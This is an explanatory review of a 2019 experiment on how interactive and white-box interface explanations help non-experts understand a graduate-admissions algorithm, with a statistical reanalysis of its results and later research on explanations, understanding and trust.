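# Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms to Non-Experts: The 2019 Study by Haiyi Zhu and Colleagues

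## The problem and the design of the 2019 experiment

In *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019) asked which on-screen explanations help people with no training in algorithms understand an algorithm that makes decisions about people. Letting users change the inputs and showing them the calculation each raised their scores on a quiz about the algorithm, but neither changed how much they trusted it.

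"UI" in the paper's title stands for "user interface." Five of the seven authors, Hao-Fei Cheng, Zheng Zhang, Terrance Gray, F. Maxwell Harper and Haiyi Zhu, were at the University of Minnesota. Ruotong Wang was at Macalester College and Fiona O'Connell at the University of Chicago. They presented the paper at CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction, in Glasgow in May 2019. Zhu's *Curriculum Vitae* (2026) lists Cheng among her graduated doctoral students and dates her own move from Minnesota to Carnegie Mellon University to September 2019.

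### Two fields that seldom met

The study concerned profiling algorithms, which use personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as suitability for a degree programme. Cheng and colleagues gave three examples from the United States. The COMPAS program estimates the risk that a defendant will reoffend, and judges have used it when deciding whom to detain before trial. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses a predictive model to help screen calls about child maltreatment. Most large companies use software to filter job applications.

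In all these cases the quality of interest is hard to observe, so developers train the algorithm on a proxy, such as whether a job applicant received an offer. Someone who gets a low score therefore has no known right answer to compare it with, and an explanation is one of the few ways to check the score. By 2019 researchers, government bodies and journalists were arguing for a right to explanation, which would legally entitle people to learn how an automated system reached a decision about them. Such a right is of little use to people who cannot understand the explanation. The study's title calls these people non-expert stakeholders, meaning people with no training in algorithms who are affected by an algorithm's decisions or take part in them.

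At the time, most explanation methods were not designed for non-experts. Machine learning researchers had found ways to approximate a complicated model with a simpler one and had built tools for inspecting models. Cheng (2022) points out in *Advancing Explainability and Fairness in AI with Human-Algorithm Collaborations*, the dissertation that includes the 2019 study, that many of these tools suit data scientists and practitioners. They often rely on performance measures such as precision and recall, which mean little to a rejected applicant. Miller (2017) had complained more generally in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* that most work in the field used only the researchers' own intuition of what makes an explanation good. He argued that the experts who understand a model best are badly placed to judge what will help a lay user.

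Researchers in human-computer interaction used surveys, interviews and public tweets to study how ordinary users perceive algorithms and adapt to them, but their findings seldom led to tested explanation designs. Abdul, Vermeulen and colleagues (2018), in *Trends and Trajectories for Explainable, Accountable and Intelligible Systems*, mapped the literature through 289 core papers and 12,412 papers citing them, and found the two fields relatively isolated from each other. Cheng and colleagues set out to connect them by designing explanations with users and comparing them in an experiment.

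Tests with people are still rare. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in a large database and could confirm a study with human participants in only 128 of them, or 0.7%. The true share is probably higher, because they checked only the 253 papers whose titles or abstracts used certain phrases about human testing. Their search would have missed the 2019 experiment, because its title and abstract contain none of the required terms for explainable AI. Still, as Suh and colleagues note, even if the true number were ten times higher, the share would be only 7%.

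### The two contrasts and the four questions

Cheng and colleagues compared white-box and black-box explanations. A white-box explanation shows how the algorithm computes its output, for example the weight of each attribute. A black-box explanation shows which inputs lead to which outputs without showing the computation. The white-box kind gives a fuller picture of the model but might overload a reader who is uncomfortable with technology, so it was not obvious which kind would serve non-experts better.

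The study also compared interactive explanations, in which the user changes the inputs and sees the new decision, with static explanations, in which the user cannot change the inputs. Most explanations in practice were static and assumed a single message to convey. In *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018), Weld and Gagan Bansal argued that a simplified account of a complex system always differs from how the system really works, so users need to be able to probe it with further questions until they are satisfied. They only sketched a future system, however, and Cheng and colleagues considered the approach promising but little explored for non-experts.

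They posed four research questions:

1. How well do white-box and black-box explanations help non-experts understand a profiling algorithm?
2. How well do interactive and static ones do so?
3. Does the effect of an explanation depend on the user's education or technical literacy?
4. Do explanations increase trust in the algorithm?

The last question drew on earlier experiments in which both laypeople and specialists resisted algorithms even after seeing evidence that the algorithms predicted better than humans. If ignorance caused the resistance, a good explanation might reduce it.

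### The applicants and the model

The researchers chose admission to graduate school in the United States as their test case. It is a typical profiling task that many people know at first hand. Familiarity mattered because they planned to recruit on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay. A Pew Research Center survey had found that 51% of the site's workers held at least a bachelor's degree.

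The case has since become more topical. Bloomberg Government's *Colleges Are Letting AI Bots Help Make Decisions on Who to Admit* (2026) describes American admissions departments that use AI to help read essays and review transcripts. These systems differ from the one in the experiment in technique and in how much they decide. Virginia Tech's *FAQs* (2025), for instance, states that the university's AI reviewer, which includes a large language model, only confirms a human reviewer's score and that staff make every final decision.

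Cheng and colleagues generated 100 fictional applicant profiles from a public university's published aggregate statistics, so that the applicants as a group resembled the real ones. Each profile had fifteen attributes in four groups: test scores, academic performance, application materials and three "additional attributes" whose names the researchers hid from participants. Two of the researchers then read every profile and sorted it by hand into one of four outcomes (strong reject, weak reject, weak accept, strong accept), drawing on their experience of admissions at the university. The algorithm therefore learned to imitate the judgement of two people, and the data contained no information on whether an applicant would have done well on the course. This hardly matters for a study of comprehension, since participants had to learn what the algorithm does, whether or not its decisions are good.

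The model was linear. It multiplies the value of each attribute by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₅x₁₅ (plus, in general, a constant)

Here x stands for an attribute's value and w for its weight. Three boundaries divide the scores into the four outcomes. Cheng and colleagues gave several reasons for choosing such a simple model. Linear models are common in practice and can approximate more complex ones, at least near a single case. Specialists also considered linear models intelligible, though there was little evidence that ordinary people could follow one with many attributes.

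Zhu and colleagues reported that the model reproduced the labels with an area under the ROC curve of 0.88, averaged over the four outcomes. The Albert Einstein College of Medicine's *area under roc curve* explains this measure using a medical test. If every patient with the disease is paired with every patient without it, the area is the share of pairs in which the model gives the sick patient the higher probability. Guessing yields 0.5 and perfect separation 1.0. For admissions, 0.88 means that when one profile belongs to a given outcome and another does not, the model ranks the first profile higher for that outcome in about 88 pairs out of 100.

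### Four interfaces and a control page

Each interface showed an applicant on a card that listed the fifteen attributes by group and gave the algorithm's decision. Hovering over an attribute's label displayed its description. The researchers combined the two contrasts to make four versions and added a control page.

| Group | What the screen showed | What the user could do |
|---|---|---|
| White-box interactive | Profile, decision, and a bar adding up the weighted attributes | Change attribute values and watch the decision |
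| White-box static | Profile, decision, and the same kind of bar | Scroll through fixed profiles |
| Black-box interactive | Profile and decision | Change attribute values and watch the decision |
| Black-box static | Profile and decision | Scroll through fixed profiles |
| Control | A list of the attributes that the algorithm considers | Read the list |

The bar in the white-box versions had a coloured segment for each attribute, showing how much that attribute contributed, and marked the boundaries between neighbouring outcomes. The black-box static version let participants browse twenty profiles, which the researchers drew at random in equal numbers from each outcome.

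An invented example, much smaller than the real model, illustrates the difference between the versions. Suppose an applicant has three attributes with values 8, 5 and 5, weighted 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The score is 4.0 + 1.5 + 1.0 = 6.5. If the outcome changes at scores of 3, 5 and 7, the applicant gets a weak accept.

A user of an interactive version raises the second attribute from 5 to 7. The score rises to 4.0 + 2.1 + 1.0 = 7.1, and the decision changes to strong accept. The user has found a counterfactual explanation, a statement of how the decision would have differed if an input had been different. The user then returns the second attribute to 5 and raises the third from 5 to 7. The score is now 4.0 + 1.5 + 1.4 = 6.9, which is still a weak accept. The black-box version shows no change, so the user might conclude that the third attribute does not count, whereas the white-box version shows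 the bar growing and stopping just short of the boundary.

Users of the static versions cannot run such trials. With the white-box static version, they could still calculate from the original bar that an attribute has a weight of 0.3, since a value of 5 produces a segment of 1.5, and that the boundary is 0.5 away. With the black-box static version, they can only compare the applicant with others, who will usually differ in several attributes at once.

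The researchers developed these designs in two workshops. Nine people came to the first: an algorithm expert, two interface designers, three prospective students, two current graduate students, and a faculty member who had served on the graduate admissions committee. Together with the researchers, they sketched explanations and made paper prototypes for the different strategies. The team then turned the sketches into working drafts. At the second workshop, three new participants, all current or prospective students, tried and criticised the drafts. One of them could not tell whether the interactive tool had registered a change to an attribute, so the team added a loading animation and an explicit refresh of the decision after every adjustment, even when the decision stayed the same.

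### Measuring understanding and trust

To test whether participants understood the algorithm, the researchers needed a definition of understanding that they could score, so they adapted Weld's. He considers a model intelligible to the degree that a person can predict how changing an input will change the output. (Researchers still use prediction for this purpose. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (Popowski, 2026), 1,250 people predicted how social media ranking algorithms behave.) The 2019 researchers measured objective understanding as the number of correct answers to twelve quiz questions of three types.

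Three questions dealt with the unnamed attributes. One presented a profile and asked whether the chance of acceptance would rise, fall or not change if "Unnamed Attribute 1" increased from 40 to 70 and everything else stayed the same. Almost anyone will say that a higher grade average helps an applicant, so a correct answer about grades may come from common sense alone. But nobody has a prior belief about "Unnamed Attribute 1", so a participant who gets more than one in three such questions right has probably learned something from the interface.

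Four questions asked for alternative predictions, meaning which of several changes would most improve a given applicant's chances. One example compared raising the verbal score on the GRE, a standard test for graduate applicants, from 150 to 165 with the same rise in the quantitative score. The remaining five questions asked participants to predict decisions, either by choosing the outcome for one profile or by picking the strongest of three profiles. Predicting a profile's outcome requires more knowledge than comparing two changes. In the invented example, someone who has noticed that the second attribute weighs more than the third can tell which of the two to raise, but they also need to know the boundaries between outcomes to tell that 6.9 is a weak accept.

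Common sense could therefore help participants answer nine of the twelve questions. The control group accounts for this. Its members knew which attributes the algorithm considered but had never seen any of its decisions, so their scores measure how well people can do using only prior beliefs and guessing.

The researchers measured self-reported understanding with a single statement, "I understand the admission algorithm", which participants rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). They also timed how long people spent with the tool and the quiz. Following earlier work on trust in websites, they defined trust as the confident expectation that one's vulnerability will not be exploited. They measured it with seven-point questions adapted from research on how operators trust machines, though the participants were not applying anywhere and so had no admission place at stake. In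 open questions, the researchers asked participants how the interface had helped them and why they did or did not trust the algorithm.

### The participants

In August 2018 the researchers recruited 202 people on Mechanical Turk, all adults living in the United States whose earlier work on the site had an approval rate of at least 90%. Participants first described their education, their familiarity with graduate admissions, and their knowledge of technology and algorithms. They then read that a computer algorithm made admission decisions for a master's programme at a public university. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of the five groups and let them study the page for as long as they liked.

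The session took 20 minutes on average. Each participant received $2 plus a bonus of up to $3 for correct quiz answers, which gave them a reason to try. The average payment was $3, or about $9 an hour.

As an attention check, one survey item told participants to choose "disagree". The researchers excluded the three who failed it, which left 199, or about forty per group. Of these, 140 said they had little or no knowledge of algorithms, 45 had some and 14 had a lot, so the sample was close to the intended audience but not made up entirely of non-experts.

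## What the experiment found about understanding and trust

Participants who could change an applicant's attributes scored highest on the quiz. Both in this group and among those who could only look at fixed profiles, people who saw the bar of weighted attributes did better than those who did not. Cheng and colleagues reported these results as regressions, in which each interface's coefficient is its difference from the control group's average. The averages below come from adding each coefficient in the published regression table to the control group's average.

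| Group | Correct answers (of 12) | Self-reported understanding (1 to 7) | Minutes spent | Trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 4.63 | 4.70 | 4.8 | 4.46 |
| Black-box static | 5.18 | 4.98 | 5.9 | 4.48 |
| White-box static | 5.97 | 5.00 | 7.5 | 4.70 |
| Black-box interactive | 6.94 | 5.34 | 10.0 | 4.70 |
| White-box interactive | 7.50 | 5.39 | 11.9 | 4.51 |

Cheng and colleagues reported that interactive explanations led to 2.06 more correct answers than static ones, raised self-reported understanding by 0.51 points and added 4.75 minutes to the time spent. White-box explanations led to 1.09 more correct answers than black-box ones, but did not significantly increase self-reported understanding or change the time spent.

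Even the best group got four or five of the twelve questions wrong, and a person's group accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in quiz scores. The interactive groups spent about twice as long as the control group. Because participants chose how long to spend, the experiment cannot separate the benefit of changing the inputs from the benefit of studying the algorithm for longer. This matters little to an organisation choosing an interface, because the interactive tool leads people to spend the extra time.

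### Checking the size of the effects

Cheng and colleagues wrote that all four interfaces significantly improved understanding compared with the control page, but their table does not support this for the black-box static version. Its users answered 0.55 more questions correctly, with a standard error (how far an estimate typically strays from the true value by chance) of 0.45. Researchers usually call a difference significant when it is at least about twice its standard error, and this one is only 1.2 times. Browsing twenty applicants and their outcomes may have taught people little they could not have guessed.

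The published figures for the two contrasts have a different problem. A comparison of interactive with static explanations should set the two interactive groups against the two static groups. The regression behind the figure of 2.06 has a baseline of 4.88 correct answers, which matches neither static group. It lies between the averages of the control group (4.63) and the black-box static group (5.18), about where their joint average would fall if the control group were slightly larger. The baseline's standard error is also smaller than the control group's, 0.22 instead of 0.30, as one would expect if it covered nearly twice as many people. Pooling the two groups reproduces the published coefficients:

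- Black-box interactive minus the pooled baseline is 6.94 − 4.88 = 2.06, the published interactive effect.
- White-box static minus the pooled baseline is 5.97 − 4.88 = 1.09, the published white-box effect.
- The remaining coefficient, the interaction, measures whether the two features together add more or less than the sum of their separate effects. It comes to 7.50 − 6.94 − 5.97 + 4.88 = −0.53, against a published −0.54.

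The same steps reproduce the coefficients for self-reported understanding, time and trust to within 0.01. The probable cause is that the researchers coded each participant as interactive or not and as white-box or not, and left the control group in the data. Control participants had neither feature, so the regression combined them with the black-box static group.

The published figures also describe each feature's effect only when the other feature is absent. The admissions study has a factorial design, meaning that it varies two features and tests every combination. Walwyn, Kingkaew and colleagues (2026), in *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions*, review how statisticians define effects in such designs. A feature's main effect is the average of its effect with the other feature present and its effect with the other feature absent. But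 if a regression codes each feature as 0 or 1 and includes an interaction, a feature's coefficient is only its effect when the other feature is absent. The figure of 2.06 therefore describes the effect of interactivity only for people who did not see the bar.

Leaving out the control group and averaging the separate effects gives:

interactive effect = ½ × [(7.50 − 5.97) + (6.94 − 5.18)] = ½ × (1.53 + 1.76) ≈ 1.65 questions

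white-box effect = ½ × [(7.50 − 6.94) + (5.97 − 5.18)] = ½ × (0.56 + 0.79) ≈ 0.68 questions

Both effects are smaller but in the same direction. Based on the published standard errors, each of these averages has a standard error of about a third of a question. The interactive effect is about five times its standard error and looks reliable, but the white-box effect is only about twice its standard error, so it is borderline significant. The gain in self-reported understanding from interactivity falls from 0.51 to just under 0.4 points and is also borderline. The extra time falls from 4.75 to about 4.3 minutes.

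### Whether participants could look the answers up

The quiz scores mean different things depending on whether participants could still use the interface during the quiz, and Cheng and colleagues gave two accounts of this. When describing the procedure, they wrote that participants explored the interface and then completed a survey testing their understanding. In the results, they referred to the time participants spent using the interfaces to answer quiz questions.

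If the tool stayed open, users of the interactive versions could have answered some questions without understanding the algorithm. When asked how changing an attribute would affect the decision, they could have entered both values and compared the results. To predict the outcome for a profile, they could have copied its fifteen values into the tool. Users of the static versions could not have done this, so part of the interactive versions' advantage would reflect access to the tool rather than better understanding.

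The scores suggest that few people systematically used the tool to look up answers, since someone who looked up everything possible should have scored well above 7.5. Some questions couldn't be answered this way, though, because the black-box interactive version shows only the outcome category and so cannot rank two changes that leave an applicant in the same category. A tool that lets people look up answers could still be useful to a rejected applicant, but if people used it that way during the quiz, their scores would measure what they can do with the tool rather than what they have learned from it.

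### Confidence, education and technical literacy

The white-box versions raised quiz scores without making people feel they understood more. Among the four interfaces, the white-box groups rated their own understanding less than 0.05 points higher than the black-box groups. Cheng and colleagues suggested that the bar reveals how complicated the model is, which may lead people to underestimate what they know, and that following it takes mental effort, which may lower their confidence. They did not measure effort or perceived complexity, so both explanations are guesses.

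The control group gives another reason to distrust self-ratings. Its members had seen no decisions and answered only 39% of the questions correctly, yet they rated their understanding at 4.70, above the scale's midpoint of 4. A designer who relied only on self-ratings would have concluded that the bar did not help.

Knowledge and confidence were also linked to different parts of a participant's background. Participants with a bachelor's degree answered 1.11 more questions correctly on average but did not rate their own understanding higher. Participants with more technical literacy rated their understanding higher, by 0.59 points for each additional point of literacy, but did not score better. The researchers measured technical literacy by asking about programming experience and familiarity with applications such as spam filters. Because of how the researchers coded the groups, these figures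 apply to people who saw the control page or the black-box static version.

Cheng and colleagues found no significant evidence that education or technical literacy changed the effects of the interfaces, but with about forty people per group, they could have missed a sizeable difference. They estimated that graduates gained 0.90 questions less from interactivity than other participants, with a standard error of 0.68. The approximate 95% interval (the estimate plus or minus two standard errors) runs from 2.3 questions less to 0.5 more. The interactive tools may therefore have helped people without degrees catch up or helped everyone equally.

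### The trust result

Average trust was slightly above the midpoint in every group. Average ratings for the interfaces differed from those for the control page by 0.02 to 0.24 points, with standard errors of 0.26 to 0.27, and none of these differences was significant. Cheng and colleagues concluded that the explanations had no effect on trust.

That conclusion is stronger than the data allow. A significance test measures how surprising the data would be if there were no effect. Halsey (2025) explains in *Saying 'no' with confidence* that a test that assumes an effect is absent cannot also provide evidence of its absence. A non-significant result may mean that there is no effect, or that the study was too small to detect one. In *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025) examined 599 articles that discussed a non-significant finding,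 and estimated that between 76% and 85% of such articles mistakenly treated it as showing no effect.

A confidence interval is more informative. For the black-box interactive and white-box static versions, the difference of 0.24 points has an approximate 95% interval from −0.3 to 0.8, so the data are compatible with anything from a small loss of trust to a gain of three quarters of a point. Halsey recommends that researchers decide in advance on the smallest meaningful effect and then check whether the interval excludes it. Cheng and colleagues set no such threshold for trust, but they did present a half-point gain in self-reported understanding, on a scale of the same length, as a finding. The trust data cannot rule out a gain of that size for these two interfaces. For all four interfaces together, the difference is about 0.14 points, with an interval from roughly −0.3 to 0.5. Explanations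 of this kind probably do not greatly change people's trust in an algorithm, but a modest effect remains possible.

In the abstract, Cheng and colleagues went further and stated that how well users understood the algorithm did not affect their trust in it, but none of the twelve regressions in their table relates trust to quiz scores. The experiment offers only indirect evidence. The white-box interactive group answered 2.87 more questions correctly than the control group but trusted the algorithm only 0.05 points more. This is evidence against a strong link in one direction, though the average could hide some people gaining trust and others losing it as they learned more. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) tested the link using biased models and found that people who understood a model better trusted it less.

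### Why participants distrusted the algorithm

The answers to the open questions suggest why a better explanation might leave trust unchanged, because several objections had nothing to do with how the algorithm worked. One participant considered it reliable, since it took many factors into account, but was still "uneasy about the idea of a machine making the final decision". Another thought that an algorithm could not recognise exceptional circumstances. A third wanted an interview to argue the case directly to an admissions officer. Others felt that a program could judge only what they had done and not who they were. Showing the weight of each test score would not address any of these complaints, and might even confirm the suspicion that the algorithm considers nothing else. Cheng and colleagues did not report how many people gave each reason, so we cannot tell how common each objection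 was.

Some of the distrust also came from the study's design, which left three attributes unnamed. Cheng and colleagues had told participants why, but some still found it hard to trust an algorithm with secret inputs, and one complained that "the mystery variables have a lot of weight". The researchers argued that this did not affect the main results, because every group, including the control group, saw the unnamed attributes.

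This reply works only if the hidden names bothered every group equally, which is doubtful. People in the control group knew that the attributes existed but couldn't learn how much they mattered. Someone using the bar or changing the values could discover that these attributes mattered a great deal. If that discovery reduced trust, it would have done so mainly in the groups with the better explanations, and could have cancelled out a gain in trust from the explanations.

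### Participants, stakes and setting

Recruiting on Mechanical Turk adds uncertainty to all the results. Ahler, Roush and Sood (2021), in *The micro-task market for lemons*, ran three surveys on the site, the first in August 2018, the same month as the admissions experiment. They judged 25% to 35% of their data dubious, for instance because workers had disguised their location or given joke answers. They found that such responses shrank experimental effects by roughly 10% to 30%. Cheng and colleagues tried to screen out such workers with approval ratings and a single attention check.

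Careless answers tend to make groups look alike, so the study may understate how much people learned from the interfaces, and a real difference in trust would have been harder to detect. Participants received a bonus only for correct quiz answers, not for thinking carefully about the trust questions.

The trust ratings also came from people with nothing at stake. Three of the researchers later ran an experiment in which the decision seemed to affect participants personally. Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020), in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, told Mechanical Turk workers that the site was trying out an algorithm to decide who received a qualification for better-paid tasks. Each worker saw a randomly chosen "pass" or "fail" and learned only afterwards that the scenario was hypothetical. Those who passed rated the algorithm as fairer, and the result affected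 ratings more than whether the algorithm made similar numbers of errors for different demographic groups. Fairness is not the same as trust, but the finding suggests that a person's own outcome can dominate their opinion of an algorithm. The 2019 participants judged decisions about fictional strangers, so their ratings may be a poor guide to how a rejected applicant would react to the same explanation.

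The use of a linear model limits the white-box finding in particular. The bar shows that model's calculation completely and accurately, but a similar bar could only approximate a neural network's. Interactive exploration would be harder too. In a linear model, raising a grade by a given amount always moves the score by the same amount, so users can learn a general rule from a few trials. In a more complex model, the effect may depend on the applicant's other attributes, so what users learn from one profile may not hold for the next.

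Admissions are also unusually familiar, which probably raised the control group's score. Cheng and colleagues acknowledged that the experiment revealed little about how people actually used the tools, and that others would need to repeat it in different settings. They suggested testing predictions of reoffending, with judges and people with criminal records as participants.

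## Later tests of interactive explanations and of trust, 2020 to 2026

Researchers have since revisited both main findings of the 2019 admissions study, that interactive explanations improved understanding and that trust did not detectably increase. Few of them used the same definitions. Some measured whether decisions improved instead of whether understanding did, and others called an explanation interactive although users could not change any input. Results that seem to disagree with the 2019 study therefore often come from tests of something different.

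### Changing inputs, clicking and asking questions

Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, used "interactive" in the same sense as the 2019 study but asked whether people make better decisions with an algorithm's help when they can change its inputs. Workers on Mechanical Turk each judged twenty cases. Some predicted whether a defendant would reoffend or break the terms of pretrial release, and others guessed a person's profession from a short biography. In the interactive versions, they could change the defendant's age with a slider, or delete words from the biography, and see how the prediction changed.

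These users found the help in the reoffending tasks more useful, but they did not reliably decide more accurately. This is compatible with the 2019 result, because a person can know how a model reaches its predictions without knowing which of them are wrong. In a more troubling exploratory result, users of the interactive versions were more likely to consider age and race important for predicting reoffending, and less likely to pick out the features that mattered most statistically. Perhaps people who can try any input mostly try the ones they already suspect are important.

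Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2023), in *On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, cited the 2019 result as a reason to include an interactive version, but users could not change its inputs. They interviewed 30 people about an algorithm that Austria's employment agency had planned to use to sort job-seekers by their chances of finding work. All participants saw the same flowchart. Ten read comments on it, ten heard the interviewer explain it, and ten clicked buttons that opened descriptions. The researchers judged understanding from how participants explained and discussed example cases. How the explanation was presented had a limited effect, though the written version caused the most difficulty. Participants could not look back at the explanation during the tasks, and some had forgotten parts of it. If the 2019 participants kept their tool open during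 the quiz, they did not have this problem.

In *Conversational Explanations*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) let people question a chatbot. Their 60 participants came from fields such as business, psychology and biology, and none had taken part in research on explainable AI. Each participant saw explanations of image classifiers, programs that name the object in a picture. The explanations used one of four standard methods to mark the parts of the picture that had most influenced the answer.

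To test understanding, the researchers showed participants five pictures on which three classifiers gave identical answers, and asked which classifier would be most accurate on new pictures. Only the explanations differed, so participants had to use them to judge whether each classifier relied on distinctive parts of the object or on irrelevant details. A participant who guessed would be right a third of the time.

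A third of the participants then talked to a chatbot that the researchers had trained to discuss explanations, and a third talked to the same model without that training. The rest reread the material for 15 minutes, the average length of a conversation. Everyone then repeated the test and the questionnaire. Averaging the published results over the four explanation methods gives these figures:

| Group | Correct choices before | Correct choices after | Change in self-reported understanding (1 to 7) | Change in trust (1 to 7) |
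|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rereading | 45% | 47% | −0.05 | +0.03 |
| General chatbot | 46% | 54% | +0.80 | +0.30 |
| Trained chatbot | 46% | 67% | +1.30 | +0.88 |

People in the rereading group spent about as long as the others and learned almost nothing, which helps to separate the effect of interaction from that of extra time. The 2019 experiment could not separate the two. But each group had only twenty people, and the researchers had picked pictures for which the more accurate classifiers also had the more sensible explanations.

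The general chatbot produced over 60% of the trained one's gain in self-reported understanding but less than 40% of its gain in correct choices, which suggests that people can leave a conversation feeling much better informed than they are. Three annotators checked a sample of answers and rated 70% to 77% of the general chatbot's answers as factually correct, depending on the type of question, compared with 80% to 87% for the trained one.

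### Ready-made counterfactuals

Users of the 2019 interactive tools had to find counterfactual explanations by trial and error. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, tested the effect of having the system supply them. They randomly assigned 236 Mechanical Turk workers to four groups and asked them to estimate Dutch house prices with an AI model's help. One group saw only the model's estimate, and a second also saw how much each feature of the house had contributed to it.

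The other two groups saw counterfactuals describing changes that would lower the model's price by 50,000 euros. A point counterfactual gives one value per feature. For example, the price would fall by that amount if the living area were 95 square metres instead of 110. An interval counterfactual gives a range, such as 90 to 100 square metres.

The participants went through three stages:

1. For twenty houses, they saw the model's price and their group's explanation, then estimated the true price.
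2. For twenty more, they saw neither, and estimated both the true price and the price the model would give.
3. For thirty more, they chose between making the estimate themselves and leaving it to the model. More accurate results improved their chance of winning a £50 gift card.

Röber and colleagues used the estimates in the first two stages to measure understanding, and the choices in the third to measure trust. Only the interval group did significantly better than the group without explanations. Its first-stage estimates were closer to the true price, and it left more estimates to the model. In trials where the researchers hid three of the ten features, the effect on trust disappeared, and every group relied on the model most of the time.

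On the paper's standardised scale, intervals reduced the first-stage error by 0.16, point counterfactuals by 0.12 and feature scores by 0.10, but the three types of explanation did not differ significantly from each other. The data therefore do not establish the paper's claim that intervals are clearly superior. None of the explanations helped participants predict the model's price in the second stage, the task closest to the 2019 study's definition of understanding.

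The first-stage gain may not reflect understanding. The model's price was on the screen, and participants generally made larger errors when they relied on their own judgment than when they followed the model, so anyone who stayed closer to its price would probably have scored better. Both of the interval group's advantages could therefore come from a greater willingness to follow the model.

In October 2026, *Interactive Machine Learning Interfaces for Disease Risk Prediction* (Ngai, Bradbury and Homm) reported a test of another tool with changeable inputs. Fifteen people varied the age, weight and smoking status of a fictional patient and saw the predicted risk of diabetes. For nine of them, the researchers compared the participants' ratings of their own understanding with scores the researchers gave based on interviews. Six of the nine underestimated their understanding of the main display,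 and eight underestimated their understanding of the effects of the inputs. The study had no static version for comparison, so it cannot show whether the controls caused this. Most participants also had a background in science or technology.

### A correlation beside a randomized comparison

The largest body of evidence on trust seems to contradict the 2019 result. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies from 2017 to 2024 and found a positive correlation of about 0.2 between a system's explainability and users' trust. They call this moderate in their abstract, but it is weak by the scale in their results section. Differences in explainability account for only about 4% of the variation in trust. Results also varied between studies by much more than chance would produce. Judging by the published variance, the correlation in a given setting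 could be anywhere from almost zero to nearly 0.4.

A correlation of this kind does not show whether explanations change trust, which a randomized comparison can test. When a survey asks people how well a system explains itself and how far they trust it, those who like the system may give high ratings for both, and those who already trust it may be easier to satisfy with an explanation. The ratings would then correlate even if adding an explanation changed nobody's trust. This may have happened here, because most of the 90 studies measured trust by questionnaire. The 2019 experiment randomly assigned participants to explanations, so prior attitudes could not have caused a difference in trust between the groups, except by chance.

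The two results are also closer than they look. If seeing an explanation correlated with trust at 0.2, two groups of equal size would differ by about 0.4 standard deviations. The published standard errors imply that trust ratings in 2019 had a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, so the expected difference would be roughly half a point. For the four interfaces together, the 2019 interval for that difference ran from about −0.3 to 0.5 points. An effect as large as the one Atf and Lewis report is at the edge of this interval, and a somewhat smaller one is well inside it.

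### Tested and perceived understanding

The findings of two later studies differ more sharply. For *Digital Contact Tracing*, Draper (2025) surveyed 101 American adults in June 2022 about phone apps that warn people who have been near someone with COVID-19. Forty-six read an explanation of how the app protects privacy and answered comprehension questions, while the other 55 learned only that such an app existed. In the first group, 35% said they would trust the app, compared with 33% in the second. Among those who read the explanation, Draper found no significant link between comprehension scores and trust.

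Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel reported the opposite pattern in *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (November 2026). They showed 128 people charts and heat maps that explained predictions in seven scenarios, including credit risk and product defects. Everyone saw each picture with and without a text written by a large language model, and rated two statements from 1 to 5, one about understanding how the predictive model works and one about trusting its prediction. The text raised self-reported understanding from 3.61 to 3.96 and trust from 3.76 to 4.01.

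The researchers then compared the changes in perceived understanding and trust person by person. Each additional point of perceived understanding was associated with 0.68 additional points of trust. Perceived understanding rose by 0.35 points on average, which corresponds to a rise in trust of about 0.24 points (0.35 × 0.68), nearly the whole increase. On this calculation, the text increased trust almost entirely by making people feel that they understood.

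Truss and colleagues did not test comprehension. They acknowledge that a logical-sounding text might create an illusion of understanding, and that their design cannot prove that perceived understanding caused the trust. People who liked the text may have given both higher ratings. The researchers also instructed the language model to mention improvements in accuracy where available. Readers of one text were told that heat maps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%, which is a reason for trust whether or not the reader understands the heat map.

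Trust may depend on how well people feel they understand, which need not match what they know. This would reconcile the two studies, and comprehension scores would then predict trust poorly. In Draper's data, 85% of those who read the explanation said that they possibly or definitely understood how the app protected their privacy, but only 22% scored above 80% on the questions. People who answered none of the scored questions correctly still rated their understanding at 4 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.4 for those who answered four correctly.

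The 2019 data neither confirm nor refute this account. The interactive groups rated their understanding about 0.65 points higher than the control group did. If each point of understanding raised trust by 0.68 points, as in the experiment by Truss and colleagues, their trust should have been about 0.45 points higher. The actual differences were 0.24 and 0.05 points, each with a margin of error of about half a point.

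The chatbot experiment does not settle the matter either, because tested understanding, self-reported understanding and trust all rose together. Across the published averages for twelve subgroups of five people, gains in trust correlate at about 0.9 with gains in self-reported understanding and at about 0.8 with gains in correct choices. These correlations are too close to show which kind of understanding is more strongly linked to trust. The experiment also asked about trust in the explanation method, whereas Truss and colleagues asked about trust in the prediction.

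Sample size is a simpler explanation for the disagreement. Truss and colleagues compared each person with themselves over seven scenarios, so they could detect a rise of about a quarter of a standard deviation. Draper had 46 people in one group and 55 in the other, and would usually have missed an effect of that size. Draper calls the results inconclusive and thinks a larger sample would be unlikely to change them, but a non-significant result from so few people is weak support for that view.

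The choice of measure probably explains part of the conflict, since two self-ratings given side by side tend to agree more than a self-rating and a test score. To find out how much it explains, researchers would need to measure both self-rated and tested understanding in the same people and relate each to trust. Draper collected both measures but reported only the link between comprehension scores and trust.

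### Trust in an algorithm that is wrong

Most of these studies treat higher trust as a success, which makes sense only if the algorithm is trustworthy. Trust is appropriate when people accept correct predictions and reject wrong ones. Liu and colleagues call agreeing with a wrong prediction overtrust and rejecting a correct one undertrust.

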